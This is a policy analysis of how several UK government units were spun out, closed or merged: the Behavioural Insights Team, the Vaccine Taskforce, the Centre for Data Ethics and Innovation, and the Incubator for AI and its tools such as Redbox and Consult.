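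The study covers American trials, mostly of letters and emails, so it doesn't measure what the British team achieved before 2014. It also leaves out changes to defaults, which tend to have larger effects, and at least one author disclosed a financial relationship that might be relevant. Still, its results suggest that a 15-point effect is very unusual. A typical nudge seems to produce a small improvement at almost no cost, which is worth having but far too little to transform an area of policy.

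### Leaving the Cabinet Office

Under the 2012 review, the team would work for the Cabinet Office for another two years and could also charge other clients for projects with a social purpose. Its first two outside clients were the government of New South Wales and a housing association redeveloping an estate in King's Lynn.

On 1 May 2013 the government announced that it wanted to move the team into a company. The Cabinet Office's *Government launches competition to find a commercial partner* said that demand for the team's work had grown significantly, and that the staff had driven the move and would keep running the organisation. The new company would be a mutual joint venture, owned jointly by the government, the company's employees and an outside partner. Central government had set up only one before, MyCSP, which had been running civil service pensions since April 2012.

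Nesta won the competition. It was an innovation charity with a large endowment and had been a public body until 2011. The company started on 5 February 2014. The Cabinet Office and Nesta took 30% each, which left about 40% for the staff, although press reports, including Daily Research News' *Government's Nudge Unit Spun-Off as Separate Mutual Firm* (2014), described the split as a third each. Sixteen people moved from the Cabinet Office to Nesta's London headquarters, and Halpern became the company's chief executive.

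Nesta reportedly contributed £1.9 million in finance and services. The Independent's *Whitehall sells pioneering 'Nudge Unit' for £2m* questioned how much money would change hands, although its headline made the sum sound like a cash price.

The government also became a paying customer. Under the terms in the Cabinet Office's *'Nudge Unit' forming mutual joint venture* (2014), the company would give the Cabinet Office the same level of service as before. The government promised the company a framework agreement that would let any UK public body hire it directly. The Cabinet Office kept seats on the board. The new company therefore began with a large client, a route to many more and a well-known name, advantages that an ordinary consultancy would have struggled to get at the start.

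### Employee ownership or privatisation

Francis Maude, who also sponsored GDS, was the minister behind the spin-out. He said that employee-owned companies outperform their competitors, and that public sector productivity had not grown between 1997 and 2010. He thought a company could expand and export its services in ways that a Cabinet Office team could not, and that taxpayers would benefit through the government's share. He planned to use the model much more widely, and according to The Independent, ministers hoped eventually to move as many as one in six civil servants into the private sector.

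The Public and Commercial Services union called the plan "back-door privatisation". Its general secretary, Mark Serwotka, said in Huffington Post UK's *Whitehall Nudge Unit, Which Devised 'Fake' Jobseeker' Test, To Be Part-Privatised* that nothing about it was mutual or employee-led. The union pointed out that MyCSP's staff had gone on strike to stay in the civil service, and that only 16% of civil servants surveyed were interested in exploring the idea of a mutual. It also said the nudge unit was about a dozen people who shared the Cabinet Office's ideology, so their enthusiasm proved little about anyone else's.

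The union was right that the team was not typical of the civil service. The team's staff had skills they could sell elsewhere, while a pensions administrator had far less to gain from leaving. But the spin-out may still have been right for the team itself, whose staff apparently wanted it. *Mutuals are best when nudged* (Chambers, 2013), an editorial in Civil Service World, raised a more practical worry. It called the model promising but warned that the public sector could lose key talent in the long run.

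The Cabinet Office at first refused to say what Nesta had paid, citing commercial confidentiality, but gave way after the National Audit Office objected. The auditors had already examined the model at MyCSP, which ministers had presented as a "pathfinder" for later deals. The National Audit Office (2013) had qualified the pension scheme's accounts for 2011-12, meaning that it could not fully approve them, because 6% of payments by value were wrong. MyCSP depended on data from departments, and becoming a company didn't fix that. According to Gosling's *Public sector mutuals*, the auditors also criticised poor governance and delays. They accepted that the deal might cut running costs by a quarter over seven years, but said the government had to stay involved to make sure the savings were made.

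### The 2021 sale

The company grew quickly. By 2018 it had offices in London, Manchester, New York, Singapore, Sydney and Wellington, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Annual Report 2017-18* (2019). By the end of 2021 it had about 250 staff and an annual turnover above £20 million, and had run more than 700 randomised trials. One of its larger British projects changed job centre interviews from checks on whether people were following the rules to conversations about goals and specific next steps. In a trial with over 110,000 people, Nesta reports, this increased the number who stopped needing income support by 3%, and job centres across the country adopted it.

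In December 2021 Nesta bought the 70% of the company it didn't already own for £15.4 million, which valued the whole business at £22 million. According to figures published by the Behavioural Insights Team, the Cabinet Office received £6.6 million for its 30%. The other £8.8 million went to a trust for the employees (£6.05 million) and individual shareholders (£2.75 million).

Beyond the £6.6 million, the state no longer had to employ the team, but it paid fees for work that civil servants had previously done. Private Eye complained of "eye-watering rates", according to Daily Research News' *Nesta Buys 'Nudge Unit' Behavioural Insights* (2021). The sale was well timed for taxpayers, because Nesta wrote down the company's value by £4.4 million in the year to March 2024 and raised it by only £0.8 million the year after.

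The sale also ended the mutual after less than eight years. Maude had defended the mutual by saying that employees and taxpayers would share in its growth, and they did until they sold their stakes. The union's prediction of privatisation came partly true, since the state no longer owned any of the company, but the buyer was a charity that said it would put the profits into work with a social purpose.

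Departments kept some behavioural expertise when the team left. The Department of Health had lent staff to the team from the start, partly so that they would bring the skills back, and by 2012 other departments were creating their own behavioural teams. Halpern (2019), in *Finding the 'unicorns'*, wrote of a "flourishing" of in-house teams in Whitehall and other public bodies. He may have overstated this, since he was describing the spread of his own idea, but such teams made it less risky for the government to sell its share.

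Halpern stepped down as chief executive in 2023 and became the company's president. In June 2024 the company announced that he would leave that post too. *The end of an area for evidence-based government* (Sanders, 2024) compared his standing in the field to Michael Jordan's. The company now calls itself BIT and offers much more than nudges. Nesta's *Four big shifts* mentions systems thinking, design and artificial intelligence.

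Nesta's *Annual report and accounts* (2025) shows that the charity still owned BIT in March 2025 and that BIT had seven subsidiaries. Nesta blamed the earlier fall in BIT's value partly on staff turnover and a difficult economy, but said that new contracts had made the company "much more robust". Many of these contracts were abroad or with companies. For example, BIT was advising the government of Abu Dhabi and working on childhood obesity in six countries with the drug company Novo Nordisk.

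### Why this unit could leave

The team could survive outside government because it had many potential customers and had found some of them before it left. Every government sends reminders, collects debts and wants people to turn up to appointments. Permission to charge in 2012 tested demand, and a foreign government signed up almost at once. A unit can become a company without a wide market, as MyCSP did, but a company that mainly serves the civil service still depends on the government, whoever owns the shares.

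The team also had a method it could sell. A client could commission a trial, see the result within months and compare it with the fee. Although the team published its methods for anyone to copy, clients still paid for people experienced in using them. GDS's methods could be sold too, as Public Digital showed, but a company spun out of GDS could not have kept the unit's spending controls.

BIT did not need such authority. In the tax trials, HMRC chose the debtors, sent the letters and kept the power to seize goods, while BIT contributed the wording and the design. BIT needed access to official records, but a department can give a contractor access for a single project. Its work did not depend on secret information, so it could publish results and use them to attract new clients. A unit that handles classified material or companies' trade secrets, such as the AI Security Institute, would find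 this much harder.

The team's departure had drawbacks, mainly for the government. As a Cabinet Office unit, the team had worked on whatever its steering board, chaired by the country's top civil servant, thought most important. It now works on what clients will pay for, so a department that doesn't want its policies tested can choose not to hire it.

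## The Vaccine Taskforce: a temporary body closed after its main task

Unlike the Behavioural Insights Team, which found clients all over the world, the Vaccine Taskforce had one client and dealt with one emergency, and the government closed it after two and a half years. Ministers nevertheless used it as a model for their work on AI. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for the taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute, describing it as "modelled on the success of the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce". When ministers named its chair that June, they promised "the same agility and delegated authority", according to the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

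### An outside chair and a mixed team

Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wanted a dedicated vaccine team separate from the health department. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) set one up in spring 2020. Kate Bingham, its first chair, said in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the original officials had little expertise in the drug industry or recent vaccine science, and no close relationships with vaccine companies. Vallance tried to make up for this with an advisory board of vaccine scientists and manufacturing specialists.

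Boris Johnson appointed Bingham, a life sciences venture capitalist, in May. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) describes an unusual chain of command in which Bingham set the strategy, reported directly to the prime minister and was accountable to neither BEIS nor the health department. A separate "senior responsible owner" answered to BEIS's accounting officer for the taskforce's performance. The permanent secretary could therefore hold someone responsible, but the department didn't control the person who set the strategy. BEIS didn't settle the details of this role until November 2020, when the taskforce had already signed at least four large contracts.

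By December the taskforce had the equivalent of about 200 full-time staff, about 80 of them from outside the civil service. Industry advisers had introduced some of these outside staff, and others were consultants on secondment. Thirty-eight people had registered at least one conflict of interest. Such conflicts are hard to avoid when a government recruits from the industry it buys from.

### Faster approvals under the same rules

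The taskforce had less freedom over money than its reputation suggests; the main change was faster approval. Every proposal needed a full business case and an assessment by the accounting officer, and the Treasury still had to approve anything novel or contentious. For purchases above £150 million, BEIS's investment committee took seven to nine days instead of its usual four weeks. The proposal then went to a new panel of four ministers, from the business department, the health department, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. By 8 December the panel had met six times and approved every vaccine contract.

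For smaller sums, the Treasury let BEIS spend up to £150 million on one investment without its approval, up from £70 million. The Cabinet Office raised its threshold for commercial deals from £10 million to £50 million. GDS had spent years fighting departments that could ignore it once its minister had left. The taskforce avoided this problem when it came to spending, because the ministers who could have blocked a purchase had to decide on it together.

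### Buying several vaccines at once

In April 2020 companies and universities around the world were developing about 190 possible vaccines. The taskforce ruled out any that could not start clinical trials that year, which left about 50. It cut these to 23 based on the likely immune response and whether the developer could deliver, then started detailed checks on 12. It did not score them on a common scale, so the auditors found it hard to compare the reasons for each choice. Officials replied that ministers had to decide as information arrived and couldn't wait to compare every vaccine.

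The taskforce estimated that any one vaccine had a 5% to 10% chance of proving safe and effective, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023). If their outcomes were independent, seven vaccines would have about a 30% chance of producing at least one success at 5% each, and about a 52% chance at 10% each. Vaccines of the same type may fail for the same reason, so the taskforce bought four types. One was the new mRNA type, which gives the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus.

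| Vaccine | First order (doses) | UK approval | What the UK did with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | 100 million | December 2020 | Used about half and donated the rest |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 40 million | December 2020 | Raised it to 189 million |
| Moderna | 17 million | January 2021 | Raised it to 77 million |
| Janssen | 30 million | May 2021 | Cut it to 20 million and donated them all |
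| Novavax | 60 million | February 2022 | Cut it to between 1 and 16 million |
| Valneva | 60 million | April 2022 | Cancelled it in September 2021 |
| Sanofi-GSK | 60 million | December 2022 | Cut it to 7.5 million |

All seven vaccines eventually won approval. That would be extremely unlikely if each had an independent 10% chance, so either the estimate was much too low or the vaccines' chances were closely linked. The UK ended up with more doses than it needed and had delivered 84.4 million surplus doses to other countries by June 2022. The large order was still sensible given the information available in 2020.

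The taskforce was also expensive. By 8 December 2020 it had signed five contracts for 267 million doses, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. The National Audit Office found that BEIS had agreed to pay £914 million of this before the regulator had approved any of the vaccines. Only one contract included a full refund if the vaccine failed, and two included no refund at all. In four of the five, the government also accepted unlimited liability for successful claims against the manufacturer over side effects.

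### What the taskforce achieved

The NHS gave the first Pfizer dose on 8 December 2020, and by the end of October 2021, 85% of adults in England had received two doses. The National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022) quotes an official estimate that vaccination had averted up to 128,000 deaths by that September. *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, by the Covid-19 Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, cites a study estimating that vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England by March 2023. Both estimates cover the whole effect of the vaccines. The taskforce's contribution was to get them sooner and in larger quantities than another British buyer would have, which must account for far fewer of the lives saved.

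The taskforce's lead over other buyers is also hard to measure. The government's review dates the British deal with Pfizer to 20 July 2020, almost four months before the European Union's. But the auditors date the signed contract to October, which would make the lead much shorter. Hallett praised the taskforce's "excellent work" but also credited decades of research, Britain's existing scientific networks and a regulator willing to work in new ways.

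The taskforce's separateness also caused problems. The choice of vaccine determined much of the work of giving it. Pfizer's, for example, came in packs of 975 doses and needed storage below -60°C. After changes to the taskforce in June 2020, Public Health England, which already ran the storage and distribution of other vaccines, complained that the taskforce's senior boards lacked experience in this area. By August, three health bodies had each set up their own board to plan the vaccinations, and the health service did not get a regular senior seat on the taskforce's programme board until September.

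### From taskforce to directorate

Bingham left at the end of 2020, and Richard Sykes chaired the taskforce from 2021 to 2022. In August 2021 it became a joint unit of BEIS and the health department, and the health department took over responsibility for vaccine supply. In June 2022 the health secretary, Sajid Javid, announced that the taskforce would merge into the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which protects the public from infectious diseases (Markson, 2022, *Vaccine Taskforce to become part of UK Health Security Agency*). That October the supply work and its staff moved to a new directorate in UKHSA. The programme to build up vaccine manufacturing in Britain went to the Office for Life Sciences, a small joint unit that deals with the life sciences industry.

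Ministers presented the merger as a way to make the taskforce permanent. In a letter to MPs reported by Pink Sheet (2022), the health minister Maggie Throup said UKHSA could "harness the strengths" of the taskforce, including its relationships with industry and its "culture of delivering at pace". Jenny Harries, UKHSA's chief executive, called the merger "a real investment by government", according to Health Business' *Vaccine Taskforce to merge with UKHSA and OLS*.

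In a paper that the Inquiry later released, the Vaccine Taskforce (2025) recommended that a National Vaccines Agency succeed it. This executive agency inside BEIS would have coordinated public and industrial vaccine work, including manufacturing. The government instead divided the work between two bodies that also had other responsibilities.

### Bingham's complaint

In July 2022 Bingham said she would turn down her old job if offered it again, because the government "shouldn't be scrambling" to find outsiders (Markson, 2022, *Government 'shouldn’t be scrambling' for external hires, Kate Bingham says*). She complained that it had still not learned to recruit people with scientific and commercial expertise. That November she told a joint session of two Commons committees that Britain was "dismantling" what the taskforce had built and now trailed the European Union in preparing for a new outbreak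 (Woodcock, 2022, *Former Covid vaccine tsar warns UK ‘dismantling’ systems for fighting future pandemics*). She had first blamed inexperienced officials, but had come to suspect "actually deliberate government policy" (The National, 2022, *Dame Kate Bingham condemns Britain's loss of Covid innovation*).

One of her examples was the Vaccine Manufacturing and Innovation Centre in Oxfordshire. In May 2020 the government put £93 million into the centre so that it would open a year early, in summer 2021. By August the expected gain was only two or three months. The government added £48 million in 2021, but the centre's board decided to sell the site to Catalent, a multinational, in April 2022. Catalent planned to invest about £120 million there, yet LSE's *Mission Possible* (2023) described the centre as "sold and mothballed".

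The centre's failure did not delay the vaccination programme. Oxford Biomedica, whose plant the taskforce had helped to equip, made about 76 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, and factories abroad supplied the rest of what Britain needed. The government also made a deal with Moderna to build a vaccine research and manufacturing centre in the UK. Britain was still pursuing vaccine manufacturing, but relying more on private owners. Clive Dix, another former chair of the taskforce, was still worried about the lack of capacity when he gave evidence to the Inquiry in January 2025. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Closing Submissions For Module 4* (2025) cited his account of a failed attempt to get GSK, one of Britain's largest drug companies, to make Covid vaccines in the country.

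The government's main reply was that the taskforce's skills had moved with its staff. UKHSA (2025) told the Inquiry that it now combined expertise from several earlier bodies, including the taskforce. But the government's 2023 review did not address much of Bingham's argument. The review assessed the taskforce on its first two objectives, securing vaccines for Britain and helping to supply other countries. It covered the third, building lasting capacity for future pandemics, only where that work had helped in the Covid emergency, and left the rest to a separate evaluation.

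Both sides had an interest in the argument. Bingham had been out of the taskforce for two years, and her business invests in the sector she wanted ministers to support. UKHSA had an interest in saying that the merger had worked. It is also unclear how many specialists stayed. Before the merger, the staff included contractors and secondees from industry, many of whom would probably have left anyway.

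### Whether it should have closed

As far as buying vaccines goes, the case for closing the taskforce is strong. By autumn 2022 it had ordered mRNA vaccines for 2023, world supply had caught up with demand, and the NHS was running its third booster campaign. The country no longer needed a team whose leaders briefed the prime minister every week. The taskforce conceded in its own paper that its pace would be "difficult to replicate in peacetime", although Darren Jones promised roughly the same pace from his taskforces in 2026.

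Preparing for the next pandemic is different, because most of the work has to happen before anyone knows what the disease will be. In 2020 the government took until May to find a chair and until November to settle who was responsible for what. It will lose those months again in the next pandemic unless it already has people who understand the industry. Ministers were probably right to close the buying team, but they were wrong to give a long-term job to a temporary body and then split that job up without putting anyone in overall charge.

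Hallett's findings in April 2026 are consistent with this view. She wanted pandemic plans to provide for the rapid creation of specialist taskforces, which assumes that such bodies can be set up and later closed. But she also recommended a panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee the country's readiness to develop, buy and make vaccines, and warned against letting the country's capability "wither". In March, the government had promised about £1 billion for health protection in a strategy that it said would "rebuild" pandemic readiness, according to its *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*. By saying "rebuild", the government partly conceded Bingham's point, though the strategy covers much more than vaccines. Ministers responded to all of Hallett's recommendations in October.

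### How far the AI comparison goes

The 2023 AI taskforce resembled the Vaccine Taskforce most in how it was led. Ministers again thought that the matter was urgent and that the civil service needed outside specialists. They chose another investor, Ian Hogarth, as chair, and the taskforce was to report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to UKAuthority's *Government to set up expert AI taskforce*.

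The Vaccine Taskforce could tell when it had succeeded, because a regulator approved the vaccines and the NHS could count the doses. Testing AI models has no such end point, because companies keep releasing new ones. Ministers therefore cannot decide when to close a testing team by applying the rule that a temporary body should close when its job is done.

The Vaccine Taskforce was also a buyer with billions of pounds to spend. It could offer drug companies a large order, money in advance and protection from lawsuits, and the companies couldn't sell a vaccine in Britain without the regulator's approval. The AI taskforce started with £100 million and wanted to examine products that companies could already sell without its consent, so it depended much more on their goodwill. The "delegated authority" that ministers promised was also less useful to it, because higher spending limits help a team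 that signs contracts for hundreds of millions of pounds, while researchers have more use for freedom over hiring and pay.

The Vaccine Taskforce's work most resembles AI safety in its third objective, which was to build a lasting capability against a threat that will come back in a different form. An outside chair and quick decisions helped least with that objective, which was still unfinished when the taskforce closed.

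## Two AI units merged into a larger body: the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the Incubator for AI

The government broke up the Vaccine Taskforce after it had bought the vaccines. Two AI units had no comparable task to complete, but the government merged them into other teams in January 2025, when it created a larger Government Digital Service (GDS). The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which began by advising on how to govern AI, disappeared. The Incubator for AI, which writes AI tools for public servants, still had its name, its website and about 60 staff in September 2026.

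### An adviser waiting for a law

Theresa May's government promised the centre in 2017 and opened a consultation on it in June 2018. In the consultation paper, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, ministers committed to seeking a statutory footing for it "as soon as possible", which meant asking Parliament to pass an Act. They thought this was "critical" to the centre's long-term capacity, independence and authority.

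On 20 November 2018, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which would host the centre, set out its founding terms in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), the department's reply to the consultation. The centre would look for gaps in the rules on data and AI, agree codes of good practice and advise ministers on what to change. Its first two commissions were studies of how data shapes what people see online and of bias in decisions made with algorithms. It was not a regulator and could only advise. Its chair, Roger Taylor, answered to the secretary of state and had to agree each year's work with him.

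DCMS called this a "pre-statutory" form. Ministers wanted to find out whether the centre was useful before making it permanent, and most respondents who commented on this approach agreed with it. Respondents repeatedly called for the centre to report to Parliament. Some from charities and universities worried that a body so close to business might not be able to challenge unethical practice. On the day the terms came out, the digital minister, Margot James, told MPs that the centre "will become independent" and would get its statutory footing as soon as Parliament had time (*Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2018, a copy of the debate on the website Parallel Parliament).

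On 10 September 2021, before any bill had reached Parliament, John Whittingdale, the minister for media and data, dropped the plan in a written statement, UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021). After an internal review and another consultation, he had decided that the centre should concentrate on "operationalising government's data and AI policy", which meant helping companies and public bodies put the policy into practice. He said its existing status as an expert committee was "adequate" for that job, and he ruled out making it report to Parliament separately from its department.

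Whittingdale's reasoning is coherent. A team that helps people apply ministers' policy does not need the protection from ministers that an adviser needs when it may have to tell them they are wrong. However, ministers themselves had changed the job, which removed the main argument for the independence they had promised. The centre did useful practical work in its new role. In a later answer published on Parallel Parliament, a minister mentioned its help to the Ministry of Defence with ethical principles for AI and its work on rules for self-driving vehicles.

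### The end of the board and the name

The centre kept an advisory board of outside experts, and in 2023 it moved to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The board last met on 5 September 2023 and closed four days later, according to minutes published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023). Neil Lawrence was interim chair. The board had also had an interim chair two years earlier, when Whittingdale was still looking for a permanent one.

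Rishi Sunak's government was by then preparing for an international AI Safety Summit and had set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute. According to the minutes, the centre's staff were helping with the summit, with AI skills and with the government's reply to a Lords inquiry into large language models. The board feared that this "surge" would leave too few people for the centre's work on algorithmic transparency. Whittingdale attended to thank the members, who told him they were worried about support for the centre amid the department's competing AI priorities. They also found the government's use of "safety" ambiguous. The staff explained that for the summit and the taskforce it meant long-term risks from the most advanced AI, which most of the centre's programmes did not deal with.

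The Record reported a similar complaint from critics of Sunak, who thought he was neglecting current uses of AI, such as predicting welfare fraud. The centre was losing staff time and ministers' attention to the new taskforce, which worked on a related subject and had a much stronger sponsor, though the centre had no quarrel with it.

Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* pointed out that the government had made no public announcement. The article also dates the centre's launch to June 2018, but only the consultation began then, and the government named the board in November. In Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023), the minister Viscount Camrose explained that the members' fixed terms had ended and that the centre would now use "a broader pool of expertise" from across DSIT. The two accounts are compatible, since the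 terms had run out and ministers chose not to appoint anyone else.

On 6 February 2024 the centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. DSIT said in *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024) that the new name reflected the unit's mission more accurately. The government insisted that the remit had not changed. The renaming did not change it, but the remit had already changed in 2021, and the new name reflected that earlier change.

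### Thirty-three people, three destinations

The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit announced its closure on 22 January 2025 in a blog post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology*. Its work on the public sector's use of AI, including algorithmic transparency, went to GDS. Its work with business on AI assurance (ways of checking that AI systems do what their makers claim) went to a new AI Opportunities Unit in DSIT. The people who studied public attitudes joined DSIT's Digital Inclusion team. The official reason was that specialists would be more useful close to the teams promoting AI adoption.

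The unit was small even before it was divided in three, with the equivalent of about 30 full-time staff in March 2023 and 33 a year later. In October 2025 a parliamentarian asked where its staff had gone. On 20 October the minister for digital government, Ian Murray, repeated the list of destinations, including GDS, in Parallel Parliament's *Innovation* (2025). A day later, nine months after the merger, he answered a request for staff numbers in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). He said the department had "disbanded" the unit as a distinct directorate and there was "no direct equivalence" between its functions and those of GDS. He gave no figure for how many people still did the centre's work.

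Some of that work has continued. The centre developed a standard form on which public bodies describe the algorithms they use, and in 2026 the government was still extending the requirement to use it. GDS also promised a new advisory panel on responsible AI. But well before the merger, the centre had lost the role ministers described in 2018, which was to identify gaps in the rules and be independent enough to press for action on them.

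An Act might not have saved the centre, since one did not protect NHS England, but it would have forced ministers to defend the closure in Parliament. Without one, they ended the centre through a written statement, expired appointments, a news item and a blog post.

### Engineers at the centre of government

The Incubator for AI took its usual name, i.AI, from an earlier team, the Incubator for Automation and Innovation. That team's *About us* describes it as a group of software developers that the Cabinet Office set up in 2022 to build quick prototypes for the civil service. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, announced the Incubator for AI in late 2023 in a speech to officials learning programming and data science. ITPro's *UK Government starts to recruit Incubator for AI team* reported that he talked about "AI red boxes", in which software would summarise the papers ministers carry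 home in red briefcases.

Like GDS in its early years, i.AI hired its own engineers so that departments would not have to buy everything from suppliers. Most of its staff came from outside the civil service. *How to build an AI team in government* (Wani, 2026) roughly estimates that an i.AI engineer on a salary of £105,000 to £115,000 costs the government £163,000 to £178,000 a year with pension and overheads, while a consultant from one of the four biggest firms costs £198,000 to £308,000 for 220 days. Wani admires i.AI and wrote a handbook on it with one of its managers. The comparison also depends on the government finding the engineer and having a full year's work to offer. Such engineers are hard to find and keep. According to the Incubator for AI's *About us*, former staff now work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

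Redbox, the best-known early tool, let officials ask questions about their own documents. According to NHS England's *Redbox Copilot*, an early version searched the user's documents for the passages most relevant to the question, then passed them to a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which wrote an answer based on them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. NHS England's staff mainly worked on getting the answers to cite the right passages, so that an official could check a claim before it reached a minister. In 2024 the ultimate aim was to give Redbox to every civil servant, according to the BBC's *AI chatbot for civil servants moves a step closer*.

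Other tools had narrower uses. Caddy suggested answers to advisers at the charity Citizens Advice while they helped clients. In a trial of more than 1,000 calls, advisers with Caddy were one and a half times as likely to say they had resolved the client's problem, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. This is encouraging, though it reflects the advisers' opinions rather than what happened to the clients. Parlex searched decades of parliamentary debates to help officials prepare policy. In January 2025 the government presented several of the tools as a set called Humphrey, after the senior official in the television comedy *Yes Minister*.

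### What the evaluations found

Consult, another Humphrey tool, has the most published evidence behind it. When a department consults the public, it can receive tens of thousands of written answers, which officials normally read and sort by hand. Consult uses AI to draw up a list of themes from the answers, and officials correct and approve the list. Consult then matches each answer to the themes, and reviewers can change the matches. The department gets a count of how many people raised each point. The Incubator for AI's *Insights* summarises four evaluations.

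| Consultation | Responses | What i.AI found |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government, cosmetic procedures | Over 2,000 | The ranking of themes was almost the same as in a manual review, but officials found approving the themes mentally demanding |
| Independent Water Commission | Over 50,000 | Reviewers made no changes to Consult's choice of themes for 64% to 69% of responses |
| Department for Work and Pensions, disability benefits and employment support | Over 85,000 | Reviewers made no changes for 73% of responses and took 19 seconds over each |
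| DSIT, digital inclusion | 800 | Officials found the main themes faster, but still had to read every response to write the full report |

The Scottish result is the most convincing because experts also sorted every response by hand. In the two largest evaluations, reviewers checked suggestions Consult had already made, and someone who spends 19 seconds on an answer may accept a theme they wouldn't have chosen themselves. i.AI was also evaluating its own product, although it deserves credit for publishing the awkward findings.

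The Incubator for AI's headline claims need more caution. On its home page, *Building a Better Britain with AI*, the unit credits Consult with saving 200,000 hours of manual review. If an official took ten minutes to sort each response, saving that much time would require 1.2 million responses, nearly nine times the number in the four evaluations combined. Consult may have handled that many by 2026, but the evaluations don't show it.

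i.AI was more careful about Extract, which turns old planning documents into digital maps and data that councils can use. It tested the tool with more than 30 planning authorities and checked over 400 records. Extract often produced a good draft, but the unit concluded that it could not run without a person to correct the results. Even so, it estimated that councils would spend about half as long on each record.

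### Two moves in six months

Dowden lost office at the general election of 4 July 2024. Four days later the new government moved i.AI, GDS and the Central Digital and Data Office from the Cabinet Office to DSIT. DSIT said the purpose was to "unite efforts in the digital transformation of public services under one department". Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, wanted the department to become the government's centre of digital expertise.

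The merger came in January 2025. GDS's *Same name, new ambitions* (2025) lists the teams that joined: the old GDS, the Central Digital and Data Office, i.AI, the government's geospatial (location data) team, and staff from the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The Central Digital and Data Office had existed since April 2021, according to the official note *Central Digital and Data Office*, so the merger reversed the split of GDS after less than four years. GDS justified the merger with findings from the *State of digital government review*, including that the way government was organised could leave the public with fragmented services. In March 2026 Murray gave much the same reason, that a single centre could tackle "systemic blockers" (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2026).

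This argument is strong for GDS and the Central Digital and Data Office, which had once been a single body. It applies less clearly to i.AI, which was valuable because it could try things quickly and had few people to consult. i.AI had begun under the deputy prime minister and was now one of several teams in a large service inside a department.

The merger absorbed the ethics unit fully but i.AI only partly, because i.AI kept a public identity. According to the California Department of Technology's *The United Kingdom is building AI for the public good* (2026), Liam Wilkinson spoke to Californian officials in November 2025 as head of AI incubation at i.AI. Laura Gilbert was still i.AI's director in December 2024 but has since left.

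### The pilots that closed

In October 2025 i.AI announced that it was retiring Redbox, the first tool to go, which more than 6,000 civil servants had used. According to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*, this was because Microsoft packages that the government had already bought now included similar tools. The developers moved to other Humphrey tools and to GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for the public.

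One version of Redbox survived because another department had adapted it for its own use. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) got it running within a month in 2024, with code and seconded staff from i.AI, and then modified it to handle sensitive material. According to *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026), the department's version had become a different product by the time i.AI retired its own code in December 2025. Renamed DBT Assist, it offers tools for specific tasks, such as checking ministerial papers for unclear arguments and weak evidence. The department's evaluation of its early trial, which ended in March 2025, was published only in September 2026, after DBT had become part of a larger department (DBT, 2026). This was too late to inform any public argument about closing Redbox.

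Murray announced a wider set of closures in a letter to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in spring 2026. According to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026), the letter listed Redbox, Parlex, Caddy and Medguard, which was meant to help pharmacists. The department called replacing outdated systems "our most urgent task". Murray wrote that the pilots had shown AI could make offices more efficient, but that widely available products had overtaken several of the pilots. He wanted to concentrate on "frontline big bets" and have the experts work on problems in areas such as social housing and education.

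| Tool | Use | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Redbox | Summarising, redrafting and answering questions about documents | Retired in December 2025, with a separate version continuing as DBT Assist |
| Parlex | Searching parliamentary debates | Closed |
| Caddy | Helping Citizens Advice staff | Named in the letter as closed, but still on i.AI's website |
| Medguard | Improving the prescription of medicines | Named in the letter as closed, but still on i.AI's website |
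| Consult | Sorting responses to consultations | In use |
| Extract | Converting old planning documents | Open to every planning authority in England since June |
| Minute | Transcribing meetings, mainly for councils | Still on i.AI's website |
| Lex | Searching UK law back to 1267 | Still on i.AI's website |

### Pruning or the loss of an experimental team

Redbox is the closure that looks most like sensible pruning. A small team had no good reason to keep maintaining a general chatbot when officials already had a commercial one, and the decision to close it came months before Murray's letter. An experimental unit that never closes anything is probably not experimenting much, and the Incubator for AI kept the two tools with the most useful published evaluations.

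GDS was also moving away from small pilots in general. *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026), its review of a year of AI projects across departments, found that departments could run a pilot well enough but struggled to expand it, because they hit the same problems with data, procurement and proof of value. They had also repeated each other's work. GDS decided to back a few large projects instead. It was assessing its own programme and had reason to present the change of course as a lesson learned, but the problems it described are familiar from its own history.

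Murray's other justification, the need to replace old systems, is less persuasive. i.AI's engineers did not leave to do that work, and by the second half of 2026 they were building tools to speed up planning decisions and AI tutoring that could reach up to 450,000 children on free school meals. Closing a few pilots in a team of 60 also could not release much money to modernise technology across the whole public sector. Murray's argument is sound about the order of the work. In *Can AI Adoption Succeed Without Digital Infrastructure?*, Dacombe compares it to fixing an operating system before building apps, but does not blame i.AI for constraints it can't remove. Wani, who thinks i.AI is a success, agrees that poor data can be the biggest barrier to expanding its tools, since NHS records are fragmented and most older council records are not digital.

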